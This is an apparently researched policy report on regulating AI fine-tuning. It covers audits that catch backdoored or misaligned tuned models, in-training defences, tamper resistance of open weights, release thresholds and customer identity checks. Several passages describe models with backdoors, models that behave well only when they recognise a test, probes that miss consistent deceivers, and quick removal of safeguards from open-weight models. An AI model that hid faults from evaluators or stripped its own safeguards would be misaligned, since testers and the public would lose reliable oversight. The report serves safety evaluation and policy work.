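| Training data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the job | 47.7% |
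| All tools | 56.2% |

The standard benchmark did badly because several of the attacked models look safe unless they are questioned in the specific way the attack requires. An auditor that has read the training data can often work out how to question them. The model with a backdoor, which ordinary sampling would have missed, received some of the highest risk scores. A law that requires tuned models to be sent to an outside laboratory should therefore require the training data as well, although customers will object more to sharing their data than to sharing the model.

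These detection rates are rough. The best one comes from catching attacks in 90 of 160 audits, and a false-alarm rate of 1% means one alarm in 100 audits of just five ordinary models. An otherwise identical auditor without the tool for running code caught only 4.2% of attacks at that false-alarm rate, although the two auditors were nearly equal (59.5% and 60.1%) when the researchers allowed 5% false alarms. Repeating the audit helped. When the auditor could only read the training data and question both models, a further audit that reviewed ten earlier ones caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

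Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Egler and colleagues counted this fine-tuning job as benign because nobody intended harm, but under a rule aimed at accidental damage, it should count as a correct detection.

A customer whose attack is caught can also try again. If each audit catches 56.2% of attacks and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will get through with probability 1 − 0.562³, or about 82%. A host makes retrying easier if it charges nothing for failed jobs and names the categories they failed. Evaluation after fine-tuning will therefore stop more attackers if the host knows who its customers are and can count their failures.

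### What an alarm is worth

Most customers are honest, so even an accurate test will mostly accuse honest people. Suppose that 1 job in 1,000 is malicious, and that a test catches 90% of malicious jobs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of honest ones (its specificity). Among 100,000 jobs, 100 are malicious and the test catches 90 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 99,900 honest jobs, which is 999. The share of alarms that are right is

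90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

It would be about 5% with the 56.2% detection rate that Egler and colleagues achieved. Even with the better test, a host that automatically refused every flagged job would turn away 11 honest customers for each attacker it stopped.

If a second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, 81 malicious jobs and 10 honest ones would remain flagged, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the mistakes of two automated tests are unlikely to be independent, because both may wrongly flag a dataset that is in a rare language or about protein chemistry. A human reviewer who can ask the customer about the job adds a different kind of evidence. At an hour each, the first test's 1,089 alarms would take one reviewer about half a working year, which seems affordable for a host with 100,000 jobs.

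Alarms are much more likely to be correct when the test is for accidents, provided that accidents are common. If 1 job in 20 damaged the model, about 83% of the same test's alarms would be correct. This suits the rule's main purpose, and a false alarm also does the customer less harm when it leads to a repair instead of an accusation.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity can reveal damage that tests of its answers miss. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, a LessWrong post, describes models trained on data with varying shares of bad medical advice. Their internal activity showed signs of misalignment when only 5% of the data was bad, while the best tests of their answers began to flag them only at 50% or more. Checking internal activity might therefore warn a host that a job's training data is slightly contaminated. It would not show that the model will harm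 anyone, so a regulator would have to decide whether a model that behaves well can fail on internal evidence alone.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a change in a model's internal activity causes its bad behaviour. The tester runs a small standard set of prompts through the original and tuned models, calculates the difference in their average activity, and removes that difference while the tuned model is running. If the bad behaviour stops, and removing a random part of the activity does not stop it, the difference was probably a cause. This worked within individual models, although the result for Google's Gemma was borderline. When the researchers applied a difference found in one model family to another, it failed at least one of their controls every time. An international body could therefore standardise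 the procedure, but not a single detector for all models.

Internal detectors may also miss the models that matter most. Many of these detectors are probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish honest internal states from deceptive ones. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it writes, so they can't detect a misaligned model that has no such conflict.

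### Preventing the damage during training

A host can also try to prevent the damage from developing. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to do this. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. They also trained models on two harmless tasks, answering questions in Faroese and doing arithmetic with redefined operators, to see whether the defences interfered with ordinary learning.

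Two of the defences penalise change. The more successful one adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × D_KL

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's predictions have moved from the original's, and λ sets the size of the penalty (0.1 in the main tests). The other, LDIFS, penalises changes in internal activity instead.

In preventive steering, researchers measure how the model's internal activity differs when it plays an evil assistant and when it plays a helpful one, then add that difference to the model's activity during training. Because the addition already pushes the model towards evil, training is less likely to build that push into the weights. The researchers remove the addition after training. Inoculation prompting does much the same with words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant.

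The last defence, interleaving, mixes good examples into the customer's data. The researchers first chose these examples at random. They then chose examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals because too many of them made the tuned model incoherent.

| Defence | Reduction in emergent misalignment, 7B model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
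| Penalty on changed predictions | 91.5% | Model could not learn the altered arithmetic |
| Penalty on changed activity (LDIFS) | Almost none | Little effect on the harmless tasks |
| Preventive steering | 96.6% | Could stop reinforcement learning from working |
| Inoculation prompting | Less effective than in the 32B model | Hindered learning of the narrow task |
| Random good examples (5%) | 87.1% | More incoherent answers |
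| Selected good examples | 94.3% | Host must first train misaligned models |

A badly chosen default could make fine-tuning fail for some customers, as the arithmetic result shows. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% correct on the altered problems, while models trained with the penalty stayed at 0 to 1%, no better than before training. The penalty did no harm on the Faroese questions, so the problem seems to be limited to tasks that contradict what the model already knows. Some legitimate customers, such as a security teacher who needs examples of vulnerable code, want narrow bad behaviour. Adding selected good examples to the training data allowed this and gave the best results overall. It also adds little to the price, since training time grows only in proportion to the added data.

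A host could reasonably apply that defence to every job, although the evidence comes from two fairly old and small models. The law could not rely on it for downloaded models. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. The final test would still be necessary even with a defence. Domingues and colleagues cite research by Dubiński and colleagues in which some interventions only hid the problem, leaving models that passed standard tests but misbehaved in certain contexts.

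### What a common international test would need

Countries need to test models with comparable questions if they are to accept each other's results. The benchmark that Domingues and colleagues published in November 2026 is a good starting point, with roughly 400 questions for each of its eight behaviours and ten answers to each open question. But it leaves out questions on the subject of the training data. A regulator would have to add them, since a hospital's greatest fear is probably that a medical model will give bad medical advice. The test would also need versions in many languages, because a model that is safe in English may not be safe in Kashmiri.

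A pass mark is only meaningful if the grading method is fixed. Domingues and colleagues cite Gupta and colleagues, who show that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different model grades the same answers or the cut-off scores change. Domingues and colleagues average the results of two graders from different companies, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. For an international test, an open-weight grader has the advantage that every laboratory can keep and run the same file, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted grader.

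The pass mark would also have to apply to each behaviour separately. Domingues and colleagues found models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but very different faults, so an average could hide a dangerous one. For behaviours such as giving dangerous instructions, they count a refusal as a good answer, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly on them. They therefore report refusals and general ability alongside the scores, and a regulator should too. The regulator could set one limit on the final rate and another on the increase since tuning. The modifier is responsible for the increase, while the original developer is responsible for a rate that was already high before tuning.

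Keeping the test questions secret is harder. The benchmark's questions come from public collections, so a customer could train a model to answer them well without making it any safer elsewhere. Countries could share a large private pool of questions and draw from it at random for each test, but any laboratory with access could leak it. It might be safer for each country to write its own questions to a common specification. The laboratories could then show that their tests are equivalent by running them on the same reference models, some intact and some deliberately damaged.

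A model that recognises tests poses the same kind of problem as a backdoor. If it behaves well whenever a question looks like a test, p is zero for every such question, and asking more of them will not help. Testers can make the questions harder to recognise by basing them on real user requests, with personal details removed. They can also examine the model's internal activity. If the model is hosted, the provider can keep sampling its answers to ordinary users after deployment. If it is downloaded, this is possible only with the new owner's agreement.

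No fixed list of questions will find a fault that depends on the customer's data, so a common test would need a part that the tester builds for each job after reading the data. Laboratories could agree on how to build this part and how long to spend on it, but not on the exact questions. Whether another state could confirm that a laboratory ran the test is a separate problem.

### The cost to a small firm

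On a hosted service, the computing for audits is cheap. The simpler audits by Egler and colleagues took several minutes and cost about $1 each, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would probably add about a tenth to the price.

A firm that tunes a downloaded model would pay more. If it ran all 3,202 benchmark questions ten times and each answer were 500 tokens long, it would generate about 16 million tokens, which would cost $160 at an assumed $10 per million. Two graders that each read 1,000 tokens per answer would add $64 at $1 per million. Generating the answers takes nearly twice as many operations as the one-hour training job worked out earlier.

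Staff time would be the larger expense. If the first evaluation takes an employee a week at $100 an hour, it would cost about $4,200 in all. If each later version takes half a day, a firm that updates its model monthly would spend roughly $11,000 in the first year. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the firm would also have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm that year, which could delay a release and easily cost more than the testing.

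These sums would be small for a bank but significant for a start-up with three employees. A government could save small firms most of the staff time by publishing a ready-to-run test, as Egler and colleagues did with their auditor. However, customers could train their models on any questions published with the test.

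## Tests of released weights and where a release threshold could sit

Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not test it after fine-tuning, so a government's last chance to impose conditions is before the developer publishes the weights. The case for a release threshold therefore starts with what happens to a model's safeguards after release.

### How quickly strangers remove safeguards

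In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested open-weight models with their safeguards removed. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The developer of one publicly available removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release.

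These tests count an answer even if it is wrong or useless, so they measure how easily refusals disappear but not how much an attacker gains. Altered open-weight image models are already causing clear harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

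In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more systematically, attacking 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways and searching for the most damaging settings each time. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for specific and convincing compliance. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a compliant model that has lost much of its ability poses little threat. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it.

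Some recent models have weak safeguards even before anyone tries to remove them. When the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). In its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist manipulative prompts well. A release rule that credited developers for high refusal rates would therefore reward a protection that may last only minutes.

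### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In a method called TAR, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model on harmful data during safety training, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original weights to make this simulated attack less effective. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity that harmful requests produce, so that the model cannot form a coherent answer.

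These defences have done much worse in independent tests than in their designers' own. Hossain and colleagues note that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), whereas independent testers have broken the best defences within several hundred. Five of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested had defences of this general kind, including TAR, and for these they used the weights the designers had published. All 21 models failed. The five defences probably failed because designers train a defence against the attacks they simulate, and a real attacker can choose different ones.

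### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still have learned about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent that learning by filtering the training data. They listed terms from biology texts relevant to weapons, removed documents containing at least two of them, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions about dual-use biology, which the researchers used as a harmless proxy for knowledge about weapons.

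The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the earlier defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles had no effect on them, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

However, this resistance is only relative. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. That would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour, although an attacker would also need the right texts and some skill. The 305 million tokens were about one 1,800th of the 550 billion used to train the model. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder.

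Later work has both weakened and extended the result. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the Deep Ignorance models and found that the advantage of filtering could vanish or reverse, depending on the attacker's preparations. With preparation, the filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the biology questions used in the attack, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model without preparation. On questions that neither had trained on, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54% against 60%. The results show that a developer can't certify a model as tamper-resistant just by proving that it left the data out. The attacks lasted only 293 steps and were repeated three times, so they don't show how much a filtered model would recover in a longer attack.

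In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered medical documents out of the training data. In addition to filtering, after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

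| Safeguard | Model size | Further training it withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Defences added after pre-training | Various | Several hundred steps or fewer |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens |
| Filtering alone (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering with active suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens |

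The two figures for filtering alone differ by a factor of about 3,000. The studies used different models, subjects, attacks and definitions of recovery, so the rows are not directly comparable. A law that required a model to be "tamper-resistant" without specifying these details would mean almost nothing. Even the suppressed model's 2.09 million tokens would take only about half a minute on one H100, by the earlier estimate for a typical job. The suppression method is interesting because its advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times in the largest model. Whether this continues up to models hundreds of times larger is unknown. After a longer attack, the suppressed model also still did worse on medical exam questions than the model that was only filtered, so learning to predict medical text had not restored all of the skill.

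*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made the models worse only at viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though it took more compute for larger models.

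Filtering has weaknesses that more computing power would not fix. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone placed it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity, and it is unclear whether it can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity. Emergent misalignment is also a general tendency, so filtering would probably not prevent it.

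### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can fine-tune the model itself to see what others could turn it into. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, its open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell close to zero with little loss of ability. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking.

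A test on the stages of creating a biological threat shows why the developer has to do the worst-case training. Human experts score about 20% on it. The model as released scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the worst-case training it scored above the experts. A rule based on the released version's score would have classed the same weights as harmless.

The researchers compared the tuned models with OpenAI's own o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's biology tests, the tuned gpt-oss beat o3 once, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two did about equally well. Extra training in hacking made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on the hacking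 tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that before OpenAI published the weights, its internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

Such a test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because a better attacker may still push the model over the threshold after the testers have failed to. Wallace and colleagues say they might have missed something because their training data was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out during pre-training. An attacker can also wait for better methods, since the weights will still be available.

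Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with models people could already download, and found that another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. This finding is more robust, because they gave the rival models no worst-case training, which if anything exaggerated the lead of gpt-oss. But comparison with existing models is a poor basis for a permanent rule. If each new model may score four points higher than the best one already available, five releases in a row could add 20 points without any of them breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend assessing absolute risk as well.

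### How much time a threshold buys

A limit on open release is meant to keep a capability from becoming widely available, at least until defenders have prepared for it. Without a limit, the time they have to prepare depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months UK AISI had measured for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

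The estimate covers only one field, and the gap within that field varies by task. Aspen Digital cites tests by two software firms in which GLM-5.2 did well against newer closed models at finding vulnerabilities and investigating incidents, at half the cost. For general abilities, UK AISI has estimated a gap of four to eight months, based on outside data. The gap could also widen again. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and it warns that its estimate is not a prediction of when open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3 had not matched them in July, when it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

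Suppose that a law allowed developers to publish a model only when closed models of the same ability had been on the market for R months. If open-weight models would have taken g months to catch up anyway, the law adds

max(0, R − g)

months of delay. With g between four and seven, a six-month rule adds at most two months and often nothing, while a twelve-month rule adds five to eight.

This assumes that every leading developer obeys. If some do not, the delay lasts only until the best of them reaches the same level. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both come from Chinese companies, so a threshold that bound only American and European developers would have given defenders almost no extra time in the summer of 2026. If the threshold had also bound Chinese developers, the delay would have lasted until someone else caught up with them. A delay of a few months can help with software flaws, because companies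 can find and repair many of them in that time. It helps far less where the defence takes years to build.

### What a threshold would cost

On July 24, 2026, amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a group of technology companies published a letter defending openness, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories within three days, by PPC Land's count, and more than 270 by August 3. Nvidia and Meta signed, as did Google and OpenAI a little later, though both sell mostly closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not sign.

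The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can recall a published model. Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to find weaknesses first. The lower prices of open-weight models strengthen this argument. UK AISI estimates that one long run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, though a less capable one at this task. A hospital or a small software project could afford to test its own systems at the lower prices.

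Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that they widen access and give customers more control, but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years. He proposed mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said the testing would have to be global, including China, to work.

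Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open-weight models, and Anthropic sells closed ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya criticised Amodei's reply partly on these grounds, and cited an incident during OpenAI's internal testing in July as evidence that keeping models closed does not make them safe. Still, the disagreement about defence is narrower than the publicity suggested. The signatories have a reasonable case in cybersecurity, particularly for small organisations that would never make a developer's list of trusted partners. Amodei's objection about biological weapons is convincing, and the letter does not address it.

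The research argument for releasing weights is stronger than either side presented it. Schreiber and Goldstein could test 12 open models for emergent misalignment, and Hossain and colleagues could attack 21, because they had the weights. A closed model's developer could have refused to allow either study. UK AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also says that some of its own safety research needs them. A high threshold would leave researchers with plenty of older models, but they would need permission to study the newest ones, whose faults matter most.

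Open weights also protect customers, who can keep using and tuning a model they hold even if its developer stops offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing. The signatories want organisations to keep the most advanced models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. A threshold near the frontier would barely affect those cheaper models. But if it stayed fixed while ordinary models improved, it would eventually cover them too, and would harm competition more each year.

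### Where the line could sit

| Basis of the threshold | What it catches | What it misses | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models, even before anyone tests them | Small models with dangerous skills | Badly, as developers get more from the same compute |
| Measured capability | Dangerous skills that the model shows as released | Skills hidden behind refusals | Tests become too easy and need replacing |
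| Capability after worst-case fine-tuning | Skills that a capable attacker could bring out | Attacks that nobody has thought of yet | Tolerably, if the line leaves a margin |
| Lag behind closed models | Models that would arrive before defenders are ready | Dangers that take years to defend against | It moves with the frontier, so everything gets through in the end |
| Staged release | Misuse that appears while the developer still has control | Attackers who wait for the weights | Well, unless competition shortens the stages |

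Compute is the easiest of these to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but it is a crude guide to danger. If the compute needed for some dangerous skill halves every year, a threshold set exactly at that amount would be eight times too high after three years. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the problem worse because it is, according to Amodei, much more efficient than training from scratch. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level. A compute threshold also applies equally to a model that learned virology and one whose developer filtered it out.

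Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but someone has to choose the passing score. Kimi K3 got about halfway through the simulated network attack on average, but completed it in one of ten attempts. A rule based on the average might have allowed its release, while a rule against any complete success would have blocked it. The second rule seems better for attacks that someone can retry easily without being detected. If every failed attempt alerted the victim, the average would be more informative.

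Worst-case fine-tuning addresses the problem of hidden skills, but few developers could spend millions of dollars on attacking their own model, and a small company or university should not have to. The regulator would also need to set the threshold some way below the capability level it fears, to allow for attacks better than the developer's own. The size of that margin is currently a guess. Developers could help refine it by repeating the attack on released models every year and recording how much more capability newer methods reveal.

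A lag rule requires no agreement about which skills are dangerous, but someone must decide when two models are equally capable. UK AISI's comparison put the lag at four months on one kind of test and seven on another. The lag period would also have to start from a public event. If companies kept their strongest models for internal use, outsiders could not tell when it had started.

Releasing a model in stages gives testers time to work if the stages are long enough. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, offered the model through its own service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23. They ran only some of their cyber tests, partly because of how the company hosted the model, and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. Eleven days is too short for a thorough evaluation, and even less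 adequate for worst-case fine-tuning, which testers can't do without the weights or a tuning service. The law would also have to specify which test results block a release, since otherwise staging only delays it.

The most workable design would probably use several of these in turn. A compute threshold, lowered regularly, could determine which developers must test, with an exception that lets regulators require tests of a smaller model that performs unusually well. The results of worst-case fine-tuning could then determine whether the developer may publish the weights, and a staged release would give an outside laboratory time to repeat the most important tests. A lag rule would be a sensible addition for cyber capability, because defenders can use the extra months. It makes little sense for biological weapons, where the limit should be stricter and should not expire just because closed models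 have become more capable.

Setting a release threshold below the capability of the best model that people can already download also achieves little, because an attacker would use that model instead. In cybersecurity, Kimi K3's level became the practical minimum for a threshold once Moonshot published the model, and each more capable open release raises that minimum. States that want a lower threshold in some field have to agree on it before any developer releases a model above it.

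## The record of identity checks on AI customers

A company that keeps a model's weights private can choose who fine-tunes the model. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would make screening those customers a legal duty. The record of such checks consists of little more than a design that two researchers published in 2023, a rule that the US government proposed in 2024 and has apparently not finalized, and the checks that AI companies have introduced voluntarily. Hardly any of it concerns fine-tuning directly.

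### How a check would work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out the first full scheme for identity checks on AI customers. It proposed that American companies that rent out chips check their largest customers, much as banks check theirs. Most of the steps would also suit a company that sells hosted fine-tuning.

Suppose a small drug-discovery company asks a host to fine-tune a model on its laboratory notes. The host first identifies the company by asking for its legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and comparing the answers with government registries.

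It then requires details of the company's beneficial owners. Egan and Heim take their definition from US financial rules, under which a beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. If four founders hold 25% each, all four must give their names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. If five founders hold 20% each, only those with substantial control must do so.

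The host checks all these names against official lists, such as the US sanctions list and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Egan and Heim would also have the host look for warning signs, such as money of unclear origin or directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern. States would probably argue about which lists to use, because China is unlikely to screen customers against an American one. The United Nations' sanctions lists bind all member states but are much shorter.

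The host also asks what the tuned model is for. Egan and Heim admit that a company renting out chips can hardly check the answer, because cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data and some sell systems that make looking impossible. A fine-tuning host can check more easily because it has the training data and can see, for example, whether it really consists of laboratory notes. This would expose crude lies, but not an attacker who uploads subtly insecure code and truthfully says that the model will be a coding assistant.

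The host keeps a record of whom it served, whom it refused and why. For fine-tuning, the record should also connect the customer to the finished model. If the host stored a digital fingerprint of each adapter, investigators who found an unaltered copy online could trace it to the job that produced it. The host reports to the government only customers who match a high-risk profile. It refuses anyone whom the law bars or whose identity it cannot establish. Egan and Heim would also let the regulator order the host to suspend a customer who later breaks the rules.

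These steps carry over to fine-tuning fairly well, but the threshold that triggers them does not. Egan and Heim would apply the checks only to customers who use about as much computing power as it took to train a model like GPT-4, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of that amount. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a customer could run the one-hour job calculated earlier about 15 million times before reaching the threshold. They set it this high because they thought monitoring everyone would burden industry and collect too much information to be useful. They acknowledge that some smaller models already raise concerns about weapons.

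They also suggest a tiered version, with a light check on every cloud customer and a thorough one for those above the threshold. That seems a better basis for a fine-tuning rule, although the tiers would have to depend on something other than compute, such as the base model's capability or whether the customer may download the tuned weights.

Some bank customers split large transactions into small ones to avoid having them reported, and Egan and Heim expect AI customers to try the same with computing jobs. A fine-tuning customer doesn't need to split jobs and would more likely open several accounts. A host can ban a customer whose attack it catches, but each new account gives the attacker another attempt. The value of the identity check therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to get another identity, and setting up a shell company is not very hard.

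Hosts could make this harder by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict such sharing. They point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

### The rule that the United States proposed

In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The plan stalled when industry objected, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). President Biden revived it in October 2023, adding the aim of finding out which foreigners were using American clouds to train powerful AI models. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published a full draft, *Taking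 Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, in January 2024.

Under the draft, a cloud company would collect the name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses of every customer and beneficial owner. It would have to verify these details only for foreigners. It could design its own procedure, as long as this led to a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. After hearing from the public, the department thought that verifying national identity numbers would be too burdensome, so the draft left them out. The draft also did not require companies to ask ordinary customers about their purpose.

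Each company would have had to certify its programme every year and report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. These reports would have been valuable well beyond the United States, because they would have shown how well such checks work at scale.

The draft covered services that let customers run software they choose, including renting a chip to tune a downloaded model. It probably did not cover a service like OpenAI's, where the customer only uploads a file and picks a method. It also exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, which would have given customers an obvious way to avoid it.

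A separate duty to report AI training applied only when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with hacking, but its wording was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. The draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, and it suggested identifying large models partly by the compute used to pre-train them. Read literally, this could have made a one-hour fine-tuning job reportable if the base model was large enough. It is unclear whether the department intended that. Cloud companies would have struggled to comply because they can't normally see which model a customer is tuning.

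The rule has apparently never taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, described it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. A 2026 summary of Commerce's regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list it as pending, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so its absence is weak evidence, but the proposal looks dormant. Its AI provisions also lost their basis when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks rest on Trump's 2021 order, so Commerce could perhaps still finish that part.

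### Who sells fine-tuning

Meanwhile, the market that a KYC rule would cover has been changing. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026. On July 2, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it also stopped new jobs for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It scheduled the tuned models built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for shutdown on October 23, and the end of all new jobs for January 2027.

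Since May, OpenAI has fine-tuned models only for organisations it already knew. This restriction affects strangers much as an identity check would. An attacker with no history at the company would have to take over an established customer's account.

Other companies, including Microsoft and Thinking Machines Lab (the company behind Tinker), have been more open to newcomers. In 2025 Google and Amazon sold fine-tuning of some of their own closed models, Gemini and Nova, and Alibaba's cloud did the same for its Qwen models. Tinker and Crusoe let customers download the weights they have trained, so they have to make any check before the download.

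Cloud companies have traditionally required little information from new customers. The US Department of Commerce asked in 2021 what American cloud companies collected at sign-up. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the responses showed no common practice, though companies normally collected an email address and a means of payment. Investigators can trace a payment card, but the person using it may have stolen it.

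OpenAI's departure weakens the case for a KYC rule that covers only hosted fine-tuning. A check is most useful when the host has a model that nobody can get elsewhere. If Tinker turned a customer away, that customer could still download most of the same base models and would lose only the convenience and the chips. If more developers of closed models follow OpenAI, the rule would mainly control access to computing power, and extending it to companies that rent out chips would make sense.

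### What the leading laboratories ask of customers

OpenAI began checking organisations that use its API in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that an organisation needed a government ID from one of its members to unlock the most advanced models. OpenAI has since added checks on the business itself. Its *API Organization Verification* tells customers to be ready to provide a registration or tax number, official documents and an accurate account of their activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare these with public registers and screen the customer for risk.

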